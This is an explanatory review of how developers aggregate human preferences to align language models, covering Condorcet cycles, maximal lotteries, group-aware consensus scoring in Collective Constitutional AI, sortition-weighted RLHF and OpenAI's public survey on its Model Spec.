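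Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, see variety as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences. They prove that if no pair is tied, Nash learning without a penalty returns a single response when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise mixes at least three. But the mixture does not represent groups in proportion to their size. Of the 23 voters above, eight put A first, nine put B first and six put C first, so proportional chances would be 35%, 39% and 26%, but the lottery gives 27%, 64% and 9%.

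### When a narrow majority takes everything

When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always selects it, so randomization does not protect the minority. The 45% in the earlier example get their last choice every time, and still would if they were 49.9%. Defenders can reply that choosing any other response would go against a majority, and that the Borda count is just as deterministic, since it selects B every time.

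The sharp threshold also makes the result sensitive to sampling error. In the experiment with Gemma, 2,048 comparisons provided about 683 for each pair of colours, which is plenty to detect a 60% majority. But if the true majority were 51%, the less popular colour would win in about three in ten samples of this size, and self-play would then train the model to return that colour almost every time. A penalty softens the threshold. With two responses, a 51% majority and τ of 0.05, the model returns the more popular response only 55% of the time.

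Developers could instead vary the responses in proportion to how people's preferences are split. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits several reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed preference shares. Developers can then sample from the corresponding policies. In the example, using one model for each group would return A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. This treats the minority better, but it deliberately returns a response that most people like less than an available alternative.

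### How often majorities form cycles

Lotteries are needed mainly when feedback contains cycles, which Liu and colleagues argue are almost inevitable. They prove that with at least three annotators and n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators and nearly 1/n with many.

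One version of the theorem assumes that every ranking is equally likely. Another gives each response a weight within fixed limits and assumes that each annotator ranks from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The second version looks more realistic because it also applies when some responses are better than others.

However, the cycles in this model come from asking too few people. A response with weight 3 beats one with weight 2 in 60% of rankings, whatever the other responses are. Majorities in the whole population therefore follow the weights and cannot form a cycle. With three annotators and hundreds of responses, chance produces cycles, but with enough annotators they would disappear unless some weights were equal. A lottery over such a cycle would reproduce sampling noise, and asking more people would be a better remedy.

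Measured rates of majority cycles are much lower than one might expect from the theorem, partly because they come from small sets of options. *TASTE* (2026), for example, counted how often the majority preferences of five raters formed a cycle among four items.

| Items ranked | Cases with a cycle |
|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 6.0% |
| Kinds of sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| AI-generated graphic designs, ranked by designers on nine criteria | 6.2–15.0% |
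| Random rankings, for comparison | 21.1% |

*TasteRoute* (2026) found cycles in 7% of its sets of AI-generated videos. Even these rates overstate the need for lotteries, because a set with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner. In an example by Liu and colleagues, one response beats three others that form a cycle. When five raters rank four items at random, about a third of the cases with a cycle still have a Condorcet winner.

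Few cycles can mean either that raters broadly agree or that the same majority always outvotes the rest. If five raters belong to two factions with opposite rankings, the larger faction wins every comparison and there is no cycle. *TASTE* therefore goes too far when it interprets its low cycle rates as evidence that the designers share a weak common order and do not belong to factions.

None of these figures concern text. For language models, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) looked at human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection, so it was the Condorcet winner. But the totals combine votes on many prompts, so cycles among the responses to a single prompt could cancel out. Dong and colleagues found that the misfit grew with more detailed embeddings in chatbot dialogues too,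 but this does not prove that there were cycles, because preferences like those of the 55% and the 45% would also cause it.

That example also shows that the choice of method can matter even if cycles are rare. No lottery is needed there, yet standard reward modelling and Nash learning without a penalty select different responses. A developer who wants the majority's favourite and expects few cycles could use Copeland RLHF, which avoids training two policies against each other.

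## Public panels: who is counted and how agreement is scored

Copeland RLHF, maximal lotteries and the Borda count all combine comparisons from a given set of annotators, so any majority they follow is a majority of those annotators. A developer who wants the wider public to have a say must also decide whom to ask and how much agreement is enough.

### Rules for a chatbot, written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues describe how they turned the answers into a constitution, or list of principles, for constitutional AI.

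The 1,002 participants matched US adults on age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not allow matching on race. The researchers admitted only people with some knowledge of generative AI, because pilot participants had been confused without this filter. They expected the filter to introduce little bias, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But according to Anthropic's 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants must have both discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Far fewer people may meet that condition than have heard of ChatGPT.

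Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The published average of 34 per person seems to be the average per statement. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicate, hateful, nonsensical and off-topic statements, which left 275. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything.

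### Multiplying agreement across groups

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members, apparently before the researchers removed some invalid participants. Each statement s then gets a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = product of P(agree | g, s) over all groups g,

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with the statement. With two groups, the score is simply one group's rate of agreement times the other's. Only statements that scored at least 0.723 went into the constitution.

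The table applies the formula to invented votes, with 65% of participants in the larger group and 35% in the smaller one.

| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 72% | 0.20 | No |
| 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | No |
| 75% | 98% | 83% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.71 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

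No rate can exceed 100%, so a statement needs the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group. The formula doesn't include group size. If one group made up 99% of participants and all its members agreed with a statement, but the other group split evenly, the statement would have 99.5% support overall and a score of 0.50.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. That understates what a statement needs, since even a large majority may not be enough. But the description does fit minorities scattered across the groups of voters that the software finds, because the formula protects those groups and a scattered minority can't block a statement. Suppose that 10% of each group are people with disabilities, and that all of them reject a statement that everybody else accepts. The score is 0.9 × 0.9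 = 0.81, which is high enough for the statement to be included.

The formula resembles the Nash product, with a group's rate of agreement in place of its well-being. Unlike reward-model scores, these rates have a common zero point, because 0% agreement means the same in every group, but they don't measure how much people care. Scores fall as the number of groups rises. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.74 with two groups but 0.64 with three, so a cut-off chosen for two groups is much stricter for three.

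Huang and colleagues set the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not to reflect any view about how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too, because they thought training was more likely to work with a constitution of similar length. The median score was 0.70, so many statements must have been close to the cut-off. Each statement received at most about 139 votes on average, which makes a score near the cut-off uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction, so whether these statements were included depended partly on who happened to vote on them.

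### The model trained on the public's rules

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

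| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings are Elo scores, which convert the results of head-to-head comparisons into points. A gap of 22 points means raters would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant. They label the row "harmfulness" in their table, which would reverse the result, but in the text they treat a higher score as better.

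The clearest difference was in social bias. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, on a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public model's answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans at every point on the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. It gave more information on factual controversies. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

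These differences fit the public constitution's emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, but they do not show that the model follows its principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

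### Drawing a panel by lot

Developers can also keep the training method but change whose comparisons they use. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition, the procedure that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to PRISM. PRISM is a public dataset of conversations in which people rated the responses of several language models and gave details about themselves, which few preference datasets record. The researchers obtained 57,750 comparisons from PRISM, made by 1,394 people.

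Quotas required the panel to resemble American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with each group's share within a tenth of its target. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members. Many panels qualify, so the procedure draws one by lottery. It sets people's chances of selection by leximin, which makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

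Suppose a pool has eight men and two women, and a panel of four needs two of each. Both women are certain of a place, and each man has a chance of one in four. Sana and colleagues use these chances in two ways:

- **Hard Panel:** draw one panel and train only on its members' comparisons.
- **Soft Panel:** keep everyone's comparisons, but weight each person by their chance of selection.

In the example, the Soft Panel gives each woman four times the weight of each man, so women and men have equal total influence. Both methods average over each person's comparisons, so nobody gains influence by rating more responses. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training loss equals the Hard Panel's average loss over all the panels the lottery might draw.

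They used direct preference optimization to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and tested them against the 75 principles of the public constitution from Anthropic's experiment. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to every question five times, which gave 15,000 rankings. No people took part in the test. The table gives each model's average Borda score, out of a maximum of 4.

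| Training data | People | Comparisons | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (original model) | – | – | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52.0%. The order was the same with smaller Llama models and under five other ranking methods, including Copeland and Kemeny. The agreement between ranking methods adds little evidence, since they usually agree when the pairwise majorities form no cycle.

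Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the values of a representative public, but the gap between their two methods is a reason for doubt. If demographic balance caused the improvement, the Soft Panel model should do about as well as a typical Hard Panel model, because the two methods have the same average loss. Instead, its result was far closer to that of the model trained on unweighted data. Repetition may explain more of the improvement than balance does. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel model went through its comparisons about twenty times, the US sample's model about twelve times and the other two only twice. The models that repeated their comparisons more often ranked higher. Sana and colleagues retrained the Hard Panel and US sample models for fewer steps and found the same order, but the Hard Panel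 model still saw each comparison about a dozen times.

The comparison does not include a model trained on feedback from 145 people picked without quotas, which would help to separate these explanations. It also does not include a second panel, so the published margins of error do not account for chance differences in who was selected. Even the Soft Panel's small gain may not come from demographics, because the unweighted model also gave more weight to people who rated more responses.

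The panel was less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 from the United Kingdom. Meeting each quota separately also doesn't guarantee the right combinations of traits. A panel could meet its quotas for women and for people over 65 without including any women over 65.

GPT-5.2 ranked the same answers five times, and its rankings mostly agreed. This shows that the model judged consistently, as participants in the kidney study did on easy pairs, but the people who wrote the principles might have ranked the answers differently.

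### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI started from its existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. By February 2025 it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people, all able to read English, in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking.

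The researchers also had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the Spec. The model might have matched many of the participants' rankings without the Spec, and running it that way would have shown how many.

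OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. A language model drafted some, and the researchers kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. A researcher drafted others by hand after reading the answers. The automated method missed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed this.

Internal reviewers then accepted some proposals for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They weighed risks that a participant looking at one prompt could not see, such as a permissive rule allowing large-scale political manipulation. This is a good reason for review, but review makes the public's role advisory. No level of agreement guaranteed that a proposal would enter the Model Spec, whereas in Anthropic's experiment a high enough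 score put a statement into the constitution. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

In a follow-up using the same prompts, OpenAI asked participants to rate six criteria for a good response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). The size of the number indicates how much a person cares, which a pairwise comparison can't record, although one person's 5 may express as much concern as another's 10. Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else rated these. In Polis, other participants respond to each new statement, which can show whether an idea has wider support. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment as one form of public feedback the company was investing in.

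### Influencing the sample

Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) argues that anyone who can influence whom a system counts can influence its values. Baum says manipulation can target standing (who counts), measurement (how the system learns what they value) or aggregation (how it combines their values). Designers can exploit all three by leaving out opponents, asking loaded questions or defining groups in their own favour, much as politicians draw electoral districts. Outsiders can keep opponents from taking part or change what people believe. In Baum's most extreme case, someone kills everybody who disagrees with them, so a system that follows the values of everyone alive adopts the killer's values.

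Group-agreement scoring can let a small organised minority block a popular statement. Suppose that 90% of both groups in Anthropic's experiment support a statement, which gives it a score of 0.81. If 47 organised newcomers were assigned to the group of 386 and all voted against it, agreement there would fall to about 80% and the score to just under the 0.723 cutoff. The newcomers would make up only about 4% of voters, and under majority rule they would not change the result. They would find it much harder to pass an unpopular statement, because they would need to win over both groups. Sortition gives people a reason to lie about themselves. A man in the pool of ten who registered as a woman would raise his chance of selection from one in four to two in three.

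Baum considers having designers adopt a separate standard for telling good manipulation from bad, since his broad definition also covers ethics teaching and the campaign for women's suffrage. They could also limit public votes to choices that do not greatly reduce total welfare, or base a system's values on something other than votes. But he grants that designers and hackers can corrupt any ethical framework. The usual alternative to a public panel is a constitution written by a company's staff, which someone could change by influencing fewer people. Publishing the votes, as Huang and colleagues did with anonymised data and the code that selected the statements, also lets outsiders look for organised blocs, but it doesn't help with people who were never invited.

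### Moral choices that a vote leaves open

Baum and Slavkovik (2025; Kevin Baum, not Seth) raise a different objection in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. Developers often turn to public preferences because people disagree about ethics and nobody can prove who is right. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see.

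One example is a system that must decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child in the Vietnam War. Removing the post protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it has the opposite effects. The photograph is also in the public domain, which is a second reason to keep the post. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, keeping the post wins by two to one. If any consideration against an option rules it out, the system can neither keep the post nor remove it.

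A panel could vote on the post without settling which of these rules is right, but somebody must then choose a voting rule. Suppose 90% of one group and 60% of another want to keep the post. A majority vote would keep it. Group-aware consensus gives a score of 0.54, which is too low for a rule about such posts to enter the constitution, so the model's response to them depends on the rest of its training.

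In Anthropic's experiment, one statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution left them out. The Osnabrück students faced much the same conflict in the story about workers' rights and the foreign loan. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and that these will need much more human input.

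One reply is that the aim was to find principles that people widely regard as fair, not the correct moral theory. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI should follow such principles and that a fair procedure can find them. People who dislike a result may still accept it if they had an equal say. Baum and Slavkovik could answer that "an equal say" needs defining too. One vote per person and one veto per group are both forms of equality, but they give different results for the photograph.

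Baum and Slavkovik would still have developers use public input, but ask them to state their assumptions and keep the results open to challenge and revision. Anthropic partly did this by publishing a list of its judgement calls. The list included doubts about merging duplicate statements, since keeping them might have reflected majority opinion better.

They also point out that some decisions need no collective answer. Someone who objects to nudity can have a phone that blocks such pictures, whatever other people think. OpenAI invests in letting users adjust its models' behaviour, within limits. But people cannot use individual settings to decide who should receive a kidney, or whether a chatbot should help with political persuasion aimed at others.
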